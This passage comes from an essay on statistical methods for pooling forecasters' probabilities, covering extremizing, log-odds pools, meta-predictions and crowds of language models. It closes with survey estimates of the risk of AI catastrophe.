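The break-even point therefore depends on her own opinion, because she can use her evidence to estimate what the peer has probably seen. It is not fixed at 50% or at the baseline. Suppose she started at 2% and is now at 20%, and r is 0.5. She should expect a peer with no further evidence of his own to have moved about half as far on the log-odds scale, to 6.7%. If he says 10%, she should go up to 25%, even though his probability is lower than hers. If he says 5%, she should go down to 17%.

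This also qualifies a claim by Easwaran and colleagues that a listener should always give her own opinion a weight of one, since otherwise combining it with nothing would change her mind. Her opinion has a weight of one before she hears from anybody. But after she hears from a peer whose evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with hers, both her evidence and his get an exponent of 2/3, because his report already includes some of what she knew.

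A defender of w = 1 could reply that independence is the natural assumption for someone who doesn't know how the experts' evidence is related. In support of this, Allard and colleagues prove that the multiplicative formula gives the highest-entropy distribution among all pooled distributions that agree with the baseline and with what each source implies on its own. Roughly, this is the distribution that assumes the least beyond those constraints. They conclude that maximising entropy and assuming conditional independence are equivalent.

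Assuming zero correlation is a reasonable default for a core sample and a seismic survey, which have little in common except the rock they measure. But people who work in the same field read and talk to one another. The constraints leave this out, and it makes a correlation of exactly zero one of the least plausible values. For the three experts, any correlation above about 0.26 brings the pooled probability below 50%.

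## What forecasting records show about the exponent

Panel members can seldom tell how much of their evidence they share, so they can seldom choose the exponent by introspection. If a crowd has answered many questions whose outcomes are now known, one can pool its old forecasts with different exponents and keep the exponent that would have scored best. Researchers usually fit the extremizing factor nw, which multiplies the average log odds, instead of each person's exponent w.

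Most of these tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tests also use the log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Lower is better for both.

### A tournament on world politics

The best-known test is in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used predictions of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which covers events between September 2011 and May 2013, describes the conditions in such a tournament. Experts could revise their forecasts as often as they liked, earned $150 for a minimum level of participation, and knew that Brier scores would be used to measure their accuracy.

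The 2014 model supposes that the experts' log odds scatter in a bell curve around the correct log odds divided by a number a. If a is above one, the experts are too timid on average. The natural estimate of the correct log odds is then

ln(pooled odds) = a × [ln(odds₁) + … + ln(oddsₙ)] / n

This is the exponent rule with a in place of nw and a baseline of 50%. The value of a that gave the best Brier score lay between 1.16 and 3.92. With this exponent, the rule beat the arithmetic mean, the median, the plain logarithmic pool and several more elaborate rules. The plain pool still beat the mean and the median but lost to some of the elaborate rules. The experts' forecasts did not follow the bell curves that the model assumes, so the rule's success in practice doesn't confirm the model.

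The interval for a is very wide. For the experts who say 10%, 10% and 20%, a factor of 1.16 gives 9.7% and a factor of 3.92 gives 0.05%. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, also warns that picking the best factor after seeing the outcomes risks overfitting. A rule with one parameter is less prone to overfitting than most, but 69 questions is a small sample.

The two kinds of averaging can also perform about equally well, as Seaver found in 1978 with eleven groups of four people who answered 100 general-knowledge questions. Their individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two averages seldom differ by much.

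### Resolved questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers post probabilities for public questions and revise them as news arrives. Sevilla scored several pooling rules on 899 of its resolved yes-or-no questions. These are the results when recent forecasts count for more than old ones, as they do in Metaculus's own average:

| Rule | Extremizing factor | Brier score | Log loss |
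|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | none | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | none | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | none | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, pushed away from 50% | 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic pool, pushed away from 50% | 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Always 36%, the share that resolved yes | none | 0.230 | 0.652 |

Extremizing helped, and it also removed most of the difference between the two averages, cutting the logarithmic pool's lead in log loss from 0.022 to 0.005. Much of the pool's advantage on these questions seems to come from giving more extreme answers than the arithmetic mean, and extremizing the arithmetic mean can produce such answers too.

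Weighting by recency mattered more than either choice. Without it, the logarithmic pool's log loss rose from 0.370 to 0.410, twice as much as extremizing had lowered it. Old forecasts don't reflect recent public news, so the effect arises partly because some forecasters have evidence that others don't.

On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, most with between 34 and 188 forecasters, a larger factor of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.115 against 0.116) but raised the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. When all forecasts were weighted equally, both scores got worse. Yet 2.5 is near the middle of the range from the geopolitical tournament.

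The right factor can also change over time. By Metaculus's measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards, so a factor fitted to the earlier years would have been too strong for the later ones. A fairer test is to refit the factor on the latest 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next one. Over the last 200 or so questions in the record, this method performed almost the same as the plain logarithmic pool or the median.

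### What a fitted factor measures

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two explanations for why averaged forecasts are too close to 50%. One is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors push the average towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and two people misread it by equal amounts on the log-odds scale, one reporting 77% and the other 96%. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 86%, but averaging their log odds still gives 90%, so this problem affects log-odds averaging much less, if at all.

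The other explanation does affect the mean of the log odds. Each forecaster allows for what she doesn't know, so her forecast is closer to even odds than it would be if she had everyone's evidence. If others hold some of the missing evidence, the average is too cautious, because it includes each forecaster's allowance for evidence that she lacks but the group has.

In the normal model from the discussion of partial overlap, the best factor equals the effective number of experts, so a factor implies a correlation in the forecasters' evidence. For a large crowd, the interval from 1.16 to 3.92 corresponds to correlations between 0.86 and 0.26. The median Metaculus question in the larger-factor test had 78 forecasters. For that many people, a factor of 1.55 implies a correlation of about 0.64, which means that together they had about as much evidence as one and a half independent forecasters.

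This reading assumes that the forecasters follow Bayes' rule and that 50% was the right baseline. A crowd with no private evidence that timidly reports 30% when it should say 20% would also show a factor above one, so the scores alone can't separate timidity from private evidence. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) try to separate such effects in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, using a model that divides errors into bias, noise and missing information. In data from geopolitical tournaments, they find that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex rules also extract information from the forecasters.

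A factor applies to a particular crowd working under particular conditions. One estimated from people who never spoke to each other is wrong for the same people after a discussion. Suppose that three experts start at 2%, tell each other everything, and all end at 20%. Their evidence is already combined, so the pooled probability should be 20%. Multiplying its distance from 2% in log odds by 1.55 would raise it to 50%, and multiplying its distance from 50% by the same factor would lower it to 10%.

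Discussion is often the better way to pool forecasters' evidence. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues compared four ways of working together, with more than 2,000 forecasters and a set of political questions. Teams and prediction markets consistently beat averages of individual forecasts. A team member's probability includes things her teammates told her, and a market price includes the evidence of anyone who traded on it, so both should need less extremizing than the forecasts of isolated individuals. Metaculus falls between isolated individuals and teams, since its forecasters can read one another's comments and see the community's figure.

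### Away from 50% or away from a base rate

The usual formula pushes a forecast away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that it should instead be pushed away from the *marginal mean*, the probability one would give before learning any forecaster's evidence. This is the base rate if the questions are of one kind. They say that a weighted average doesn't behave as if it had collected the forecasters' information, and that moving it away from the marginal mean corrects this.

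The choice of reference matters most when the base rate is far from 50%, as it is for the three experts. On Metaculus, 36% of questions resolved yes, so the two references are much closer together and the site's data can't severely test the choice.

Neyman and Roughgarden studied extremizing away from a known prior in a 2021 paper, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, without assuming a particular model of the experts' evidence. The forecaster chooses a rule for combining estimates of an unknown quantity. An adversary then chooses how the experts' evidence relates to the truth and to each other's evidence, to try to make the rule perform badly. Neyman and Roughgarden judge the rule by how close its squared error comes to that of someone who knows everything the experts know between them.

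Without some restriction on the adversary, no rule can guarantee anything useful. Imagine that two people each see one of two fair coin tosses and must predict whether the tosses match. Each says 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases with a condition called *projective substitutes*. Roughly, it says that an additional expert adds less when one has already heard from more of the others. They then show that one should average the estimates and move the average away from the prior by the factor

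n × (√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This factor equals 1 for one expert, 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It gives the best worst-case guarantee among rules that move the average by a fixed multiple. In the normal model, these factors correspond to correlations of 0.56 to 0.58, so the worst-case analysis gives nearly the same result as assuming that experts share a little over half of their evidence.

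Sevilla applied this factor to the log odds of the Metaculus forecasts. When he pushed the forecasts away from 50%, the log loss was 0.351, almost the same as with the best fitted factor. Pushing them away from 36% reduced the log loss to 0.340 and the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106. This was the best rule he tested. The 36% came from the outcomes of the same questions, which nobody knew beforehand. Sevilla resampled 995 resolved questions to see how much that share might vary, and took the result as weak evidence that it is fairly stable.

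These results support using a base rate rather than 50%, though the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. It concerns estimates of a quantity under squared error, and Sevilla applied it to log odds by analogy. Neyman told him that it isn't clear what the prior log odds should mean in this setting, and that the data should ultimately determine the factor. He also suspects that one should extremize less when the forecasts are close together, which matches the normal model's result for the reports of 10%, 10% and 20%.

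A single base rate for a whole website is also a crude baseline, since it gives a question about a volcanic eruption the same prior as one about an election. One reader of Sevilla's post suggested using the pooled forecast on the same question from an earlier date. Another suggestion was to ask a second group, trained in calibration but with little knowledge of the subject, and use its answer as the baseline. Both are meant to estimate what people would think without the experts' private evidence. Earlier forecasts already contain some of the experts' knowledge, but trained generalists could provide a baseline for a new question.

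With Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for three people, the three experts' pooled forecast is 25% if the reference is 2% and 6% if the reference is 50%.

### Learning a weight for each forecaster

Forecasting records can be used to estimate which experts to trust, as well as how far to extremize the average. Learning whom to trust is harder with logarithmic pooling than with linear pooling, because one extreme error can ruin the pool's record. Suppose that two experts have equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of one in a million while the other gives it 50%. If the event happens, the pool has a log loss of 6.9, while the second expert's loss is only 0.7. The pool's loss grows without limit as the first expert's probability approaches zero, and changing the weights later cannot undo it.

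Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, solve the problem by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so events they give a one-in-a-million chance almost never happen. Over T questions, the expected total shortfall against the best fixed weights then grows no faster than √T × log T, which is nearly the same guarantee as their earlier method gives for bounded scores. The guarantee still holds if experts understate probabilities by up to a constant factor.

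The method can learn that one expert deserves twice the influence of another, but it can't learn to extremize, because their weights always sum to one. Extremizing requires letting the sum vary too, as the recent work on language models does.

### Crowds of language models

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, so researchers can fit weights on one set of questions and test them on another. The models are an unusual crowd because they were trained on much of the same text, and some were trained on other models' output.

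Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used ForecastBench, a collection of questions drawn from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data. They divided 70 model configurations into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 subquestions that all its members had answered. In each group they identified the best single model and asked whether two weaker ones could match it. They fitted the weights on half the subquestions and scored them on the other half, with these results for 1,121 pairs:

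| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best single model | Pairs that matched or beat both of their members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learning the weights helped a great deal, and the learned linear pool clearly did best. It produced a pair at least as good as the best single model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 8 for the learned log-odds pool. Much of this gap may come from how the weights work, since in both rules they can have any nonnegative sum. When the linear weights sum to less than one, every forecast moves towards zero, so two reports of 50% can become 40%. The learned log-odds rule leaves two reports of 50% at 50% whatever the weights. The linear rule can therefore adjust for a set in which most events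 don't happen, which the log-odds rule can't do. A log-odds rule with a base rate as its reference point would be a fairer competitor, but Peng and colleagues did not include one.

The results also depend on hindsight. Peng and colleagues chose the best single model by its score on the test questions, and each group's success comes from the best pair among many. They split subquestions at random, so parts of the same question could fall on both sides of the split.

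Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Models may already know how a question turned out if it resolved before their training ended, so he trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 later ones. Both had better Brier scores than every individual model and than the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool. The regression did about as well as the network, which suggests that the gain comes from weighting the models differently and not from anything more complicated. Contamination exaggerated the advantage of the large commercial models, which seemed 35.8% better than the small ones on all questions but 8.9% better on the later ones.

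Without learned weights, the choice of average makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that produces ten forecasts for each question. The mean of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest 0.1142. All three did much better than one forecast chosen at random, but the gains shrank quickly after the first few forecasts. An additional model that examined the disagreements and tried to resolve them did substantially better than the mean, though this process is closer to a panel discussion than to a pooling rule.

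Other tests found little or no gain from pooling. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models and a group of people judged the prospects of new ventures before anyone knew the results. The best model's judgments had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. Combining it with another strong model raised the correlation to 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant. Combining it with the best human lowered the correlation to 0.67, and a pool of all 20 models also did worse than the best one alone. These pools combined scores and rankings, so the study did not test pooling of log odds, but it shows that weak members can easily worsen an unweighted pool.

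The models' errors are strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites that work as part of the evidence that more capable models' errors are more correlated. Peng and colleagues mention that the strongest models' forecasts are also often highly correlated, and that weaker but more varied models can add more to a pool.

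This fits the way gains level off as models are added. In Peng and colleagues' data, a learned linear pool of two models matched the best single model in 11 groups, a pool of three did so in 12, and pools of four and five did so in 11 each. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.8, going from two models to five raises the effective number only from 1.11 to 1.19. Anyone who asks ten leading models for a probability and multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would therefore be far too confident.

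### Events that have not happened yet

All of these factors come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and many of the events happened, including more than a third of those in the 899 Metaculus questions. For rare events, the same factor can raise or lower the forecast, depending on the starting point. If a crowd's logarithmic pool is 1%, pushing it away from 50% by a factor of 1.55 gives 0.08%. Pushing it away from a starting probability of 0.1% by the same factor gives 3.5%, more than forty times as high.

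A longer record of rare events would settle such a difference only slowly. Suppose one rule gives 0.5% to each of 100 unrelated events and another gives each 2%. The chance that none happens is 61% under the first rule and 13% under the second, so if none happened, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first would be less than five. The Brier score helps even less. If an event's true probability is 1%, saying 0.1% instead raises the expected score by only 0.00008, while the differences between rules on Metaculus were mostly several thousandths.

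Long-range questions can also take decades to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* looks at forecasts of slow changes with low base rates, such as whether countries' borders would move or whether states would acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists in Tetlock's project answered the questions in 1988 and 1997, and some could not be fully resolved until 2022. Such events had happened before, so a forecaster could start from a known frequency. An event that has never happened has no such frequency, and people who disagree about it may disagree mainly about the baseline. A fitted factor cannot supply that baseline, because it only determines how far to move from one.

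## Asking experts what the others know

A factor fitted to past forecasts doesn't help with a new kind of question or a panel that has no track record. The panel's probabilities alone don't show how much of the evidence its members share, as *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) also points out, so several researchers have added a second question. Each person gives her own probability, then reports what she thinks everybody knows or what she expects the others to say.

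### Betting on what everybody knows

Chen, Fine and Huberman tested such a question at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (2002; journal version 2004). They ran five sessions, each with nine to eleven Stanford students. In every round, one of ten equally likely states, A to J, was the true one. An urn held three balls for the true state and one for each of the others, so a draw of F was three times as likely if F was the true state as if it was not. The students saw some draws privately and others in common.

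Each student then spread two sets of 100 tickets over the ten states. The first set was her best bet, and the experimenters paid her for it by the logarithmic score. The second set answered the question "What do we all know?" The experimenters matched her with the player whose second set looked most like hers. They paid her more if the match was closer and if her partner had put many tickets on the true state. She couldn't control her partner's tickets, so she could only try to match somebody. Players can only match on something they both know, and an informative match pays better than an uninformative one, so the most profitable spread to agree on is the one that the common draws support.

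Write Pᵢ for a player's first report and Qᵢ for her second. The pool is

pooled P(x) = c × [P₁(x) / Q₁(x)]^β₁ × … × [Pₙ(x) / Qₙ(x)]^βₙ

The exponents correct for attitudes to risk, which Chen and colleagues estimated from an earlier trading game. A cautious player spreads her tickets too evenly, so her exponent is above one. Dividing by Qᵢ again corrects for the baseline, this time using one that the players report. But this formula removes every copy of the public evidence without adding one back. For sessions in which everyone saw the same draws, Chen and colleagues also give a version that multiplies by Q(x) once, as Dietrich's formula does.

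They measured each method by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the opinion of someone who had seen every draw. The table gives this as a percentage of the divergence for a player who bets evenly on all ten states, so lower is better and 100% means the method did no better than that player.

| Public draws | No correction | Divided by reported public information | Corrected with the true public information | Best player | Market price |
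|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by all | 157% | 62% | 21% | 70% | 64% |
| Two, seen by all (second group) | 205% | 56% | 18% | 65% | 69% |
| One, seen by all | 152% | 43% | 22% | 62% | 81% |
| One, seen by half | 60% | 50% | 44% | 67% | 53% |
| Two different draws, one for each player | 58% | 66% | 31% | 77% | 52% |

In earlier sessions with only private draws, the uncorrected pool scored between 14% and 28%. One or two public draws made it worse than an even bet in three sessions. Dividing by the reported public information beat the best player every time and the market four times out of five. But in the session with two different public draws, dividing did worse than no correction.

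Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the students' reports of the public information, because the pool did much better when they used the true public information. Part of the gap may come from the formula, since the calculation with the true information also restores one copy of it. But the reports were certainly imperfect. In a sample screen in the paper, a player had drawn A and F privately and had seen E and I in common. Based on the common draws alone, E and I should each get 21 tickets and every other state should get 7. The player put 25 each on E and I, 10 each on A and F, and 5 on each of the others. Some private evidence had gone into the public report, so the division would remove it as if everyone had it.

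Markets have this problem too. In *Pari-mutuel information aggregation mechanisms with public knowledge*, Bullen and McKenzie found a "public knowledge bias" in laboratory betting pools, which limited how well the pools combined what the bettors knew.

### Guessing the others' average

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person an easier second question, which is what the average of the other people's forecasts will be. Someone with private evidence knows that the others haven't seen it, so her guess will lie between her own forecast and the forecast that the shared evidence supports. The average forecast will therefore be farther from the shared-evidence forecast than the average guess is, and one can correct it by moving it further in the same direction.

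Suppose that a crowd is estimating the chance θ that a coin lands heads. Everyone has shared evidence worth m flips, which supports a chance of s. A fraction p of the crowd have also each seen a private sample of l flips. Someone with a private sample gives it the weight w = l/(l + m), so a sample with a share tᵢ of heads leads to the forecast

fᵢ = s + w × (tᵢ − s)

She now thinks the chance of heads is fᵢ, so she expects other private samples to average fᵢ too. Only a fraction p of the others have one, and they give it the weight w, so her guess about the others is

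gᵢ = s + pw × (fᵢ − s)

People with no private sample answer s to both questions. Write k for pw. In a large crowd the private samples average θ, so the average forecast is f = s + k(θ − s) and the average guess is g = s + k²(θ − s). Solving for θ gives

θ = f + (f − g) / k

Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 60%. The shared evidence is worth ten flips and supports 40%, and each person has also seen ten flips of her own, so k is 1/2. The average forecast is 50% and the average guess is 45%. Adding more people would not bring the average forecast closer to 60%, because each of them would also give half her weight to the misleading 40%. Dividing the 5-point gap between the average forecast and the average guess by 1/2 gives the 10 points missing from the average forecast.

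Since the decision maker seldom knows k, Palley and Soll recommend the *minimal pivot*, f + (f − g), which assumes that k is 1 and so makes the smallest correction the model allows. In the example it gives 55%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds the gap twice, which happens to give exactly 60% here. Adding the gap ψ times leaves 1 − ψk times the error of the plain average. Because k lies between 0 and 1, any ψ up to 2 leaves an error no larger than the average's, which is why Rilling chose 2. The guarantee holds only for large crowds that fit the model.

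Rilling also reanalysed the data from Palley and Soll's coin and grocery studies. These are the root mean squared errors, in percentage points for the coins:

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have private samples | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people share one extra sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
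| Prices of groceries | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The correction helped in every task, but by much less for groceries than for the coins that best fit the model. Across twelve data sets, including later studies, Rilling calculated the multiple ψ that would have worked best. It was above 1 in all twelve, above 2 in nine and above 5 in six. One explanation is that private evidence is scarce in most crowds. Another is that people underestimate how different the others' answers will be, which would also make the gap too small.

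Palley and Soll also noticed that both forecasts and guesses in the coin study were distorted towards 50%, perhaps because participants already believed that coins are fair. As a result, the minimal pivot helped most with nearly fair coins and least with those that almost always landed the same way. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use it on improbable events.

Later variants use the same two answers to decide how much weight each person should get. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights people in proportion to the distance between their own forecast and their guess about the others, since someone who expects to disagree with the crowd may know something it doesn't. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) chooses weights that would make the weighted average of the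 guesses about the others match the crowd's actual average forecast, which tends to give more weight to people who predict the others well.

### Finding the baseline of a single event

Palley and Soll treat a single event as one more flip of a coin whose earlier flips everyone has seen. This fits a coup or a scientific discovery poorly, because nobody has seen earlier draws from the same process. Rilling's comparison does include one-off events, the results of American college basketball games. The neutral pivot lowered the root mean squared error from 0.436 to 0.423 for 24 games in the round of 16, and from 0.434 to 0.431 for 96 games in the round of 64. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.5. The gains on trivia questions were larger, from 0.319 to 0.238 in one set of 100 and from 0.460 to 0.422 in another.

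Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, use the guesses to estimate the baseline itself. They suppose that everyone starts from the same probability and then receives a signal that is conditionally independent of the others'. In the simplest case, let A₁ be the average forecast that the crowd would give if the event is true, and A₀ the average if it is false. A person who gives the event probability P should then guess that the others will average

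M = P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₀

M is a linear function of P. Someone with no private evidence expects the others' average forecast to equal her own, so M equals P at the baseline. One can therefore estimate the baseline by fitting a line through everyone's pairs of answers and finding the probability where M equals P.

Suppose the experts who say 10%, 10% and 20% guess that the others will average 4%, 4% and 6.5%. The guess rises by 0.25 points for each point of the forecast, and the line meets M = P at 2%, which is the starting probability they had in fact shared. (Their guesses about each other are badly off, but the method needs only the line.) The rules discussed here make very different use of these answers:

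| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, no second question | 13.3% |
| Martinie and colleagues' weights | 15.3% |
| Minimal pivot | 21.8% |
| Neutral pivot | 30.3% |
| Palley and Soll's full correction, with k = 1/4 | 47.3% |
| Peker and Wilkening's rule | 76% to 90% |
| Dietrich's formula, with the estimated baseline of 2% | 88.1% |

Peker and Wilkening multiply the distance in log odds between the estimated baseline and the arithmetic mean by 2.5 to 3. They get the baseline from the second question, but they take this exponent from earlier work on extremizing. The pivots give lower answers because they work in percentage points and because Palley and Soll treat the event like a coin flip, where even unlimited evidence reveals only the coin's chance of heads. In Peker and Wilkening's simplest case, the question already has an answer, and enough independent signals would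 reveal it.

Their test used 908 true-or-false tasks on science, state capitals, the value of artworks and American football. In 284 of them the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, usually because people were too ready to believe a false statement. Moving the average away from 50% therefore pushed it in the right direction in 624 tasks, compared with 701 when it was moved away from the estimated baseline. With extremizing factors of 2.5 and 3, using the estimated baseline instead of 50% improved the Brier score by 0.056 and 0.066 on average. The median improvement was at most 0.002, so most of the gain came from a minority of questions on which extremizing from 50% went badly wrong. The gains were clear for science and state capitals, but the two methods did about equally well on artworks and football.

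These are questions with known answers, put to crowds of about 80 to 100 people. A crowd that size averages out much of the careless guessing, which a group of three experts can't do. If the expert at 20% had guessed 5% instead of 6.5%, the estimated baseline would be 3.3%, and Dietrich's formula would give 72%. If she had guessed 8%, the estimated baseline would be zero and the method would fail. Even with large crowds, Peker and Wilkening had to exclude two science questions because the estimate fell outside 0 to 1.

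### Asking for the ingredients

A more direct approach is to ask each expert for her starting probability, a list of the evidence she has used since then, and a likelihood ratio for each item. Comparing the lists would reveal evidence that only two experts share, which a single question about the group's average can't isolate. The pooler can also check each expert's arithmetic. Suppose an expert starts at 2% and lists three items with ratios of 3, 3 and 2. Together they imply a probability of 27%, so if she reports 10%, she has overrated an item, listed overlapping items as separate, or left out some evidence against the event. The pooler can ask her which it was.

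To see how the lists would enter the pool, suppose the three experts have read the same argument and give it ratios of 5, 3 and 8. They are judging the same item, so it makes sense to average their ratios geometrically, which gives 4.9. Dividing each expert's total ratio by her ratio for the argument leaves 1.09, 1.81 and 1.53 for the private evidence. The product of these three and 4.9 is 14.9, which raises the probability from 2% to 23%.

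The answer can be far off if the experts all make the same error in their stated ratios. If all three overstate the shared argument's ratio by a factor of two but give correct final probabilities, the method treats too much of their evidence as shared, and the pooled odds are a quarter of what they should be. An answer that should have been 55% would be reported as 23%.

It is hard to establish how well people judge such ratios for the evidence that matters, because nobody knows the correct ratio for an argument or a newspaper report. Psychologists have mostly studied artificial cases. In Ward Edwards's best-known example, from the 1960s, someone draws twelve chips, with replacement, from one of two equally likely bags, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Eight chips are red and four are blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag, but by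 Bayes' rule the chance is 97%. Edwards proposed asking people only for the likelihood ratios of single items and having a computer multiply them. This removes errors in combining evidence, but it doesn't correct wrong ratios, and the person must still judge each item in light of those already counted.

The Hewlett-Packard sessions tested the related skill of saying what one would think given only part of one's evidence. The students knew exactly which draws were public and still reported the public information imperfectly. Experts seldom know so exactly what evidence they share, so it seems wise to ask them to list their evidence even if one doesn't trust the numbers they attach to it. Knowing that all three experts relied on the same argument is useful even to someone who chooses the exponent by judgment.

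### Careless and strategic answers

A careless person may give the same answer to both questions. This does no harm under a pivot, because there is no gap between the answers and the result is the plain average. If everyone does it in Peker and Wilkening's method, the fitted line coincides with M = P and there is no baseline to find. In Chen and colleagues' formula, Pᵢ/Qᵢ equals 1 for every state, so the person's private evidence drops out.

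Their game can also fail when everyone plays it well. Any spread of tickets that all the players agree on is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only her own tickets. If they all put ten tickets on each state, dividing by the second report changes nothing and the public evidence is counted many times. Chen and colleagues made informative spreads pay better to discourage this, but the payment depends on the true state, so the game can't be settled until the outcome is known. A guess about the others' average can be scored as soon as everyone has answered, which is a considerable advantage when the event may be decades away. No similar score exists for a starting probability or a likelihood ratio.

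An expert who wants to influence the result can move it further under these methods than under simple averaging. In a panel of three, raising her own forecast by 10 points raises the arithmetic mean by 3.3 points but the neutral pivot by 10. She can also report her forecast honestly but lower her guess about the others, which widens the gap between the two. If the pooler instead divides each report by that expert's own starting probability, she can exaggerate her evidence by claiming to have started lower. In the example with a common start of 2%, a single expert who falsely says she started at 1% raises the group's probability from 88% to 94%.

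Experts may distort their forecasts strategically even when they haven't thought about the pooling rule. Gemmi and Valchev (2023) find evidence in *Biased Surveys* that professional forecasters overreact to their own information and underreact to common information. They attribute this to an incentive to stand out from rivals. The average of such forecasts already gives shared evidence less weight than usual, so a pivot designed for honest forecasters may overcorrect. Gemmi and Valchev found no such bias in forecasts made without strategic incentives, which is a good reason to collect both answers anonymously.

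## Pooling experts' estimates of AI catastrophe

Nobody can fit an exponent to past forecasts of AI catastrophe, since hardly any of their deadlines have passed. Anyone pooling current estimates has to judge from other evidence how much information the experts share. They also have to check that the experts answered the same question, because published estimates differ in what counts as a catastrophe and how soon it must happen.

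### The estimates and the questions behind them

The best-known early set of estimates comes from a persuasion tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The Institute summarised each group by its median. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

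The other long-running source is a survey of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its main question about catastrophe sets no date and asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers from 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

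The 2024 round came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These results summarise the researchers' estimates but not the arguments behind them.

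The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Members estimated the chance that, within five years, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the people then living. They answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Institute again used medians and also analysed the members' written reasons.

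A fourth source, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. The paper's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the Institute's, for example a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

| Source | Event | By when | Estimate |
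|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% (medians) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
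| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% (expert medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% (expert medians) |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | E.g. a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, for each risk | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

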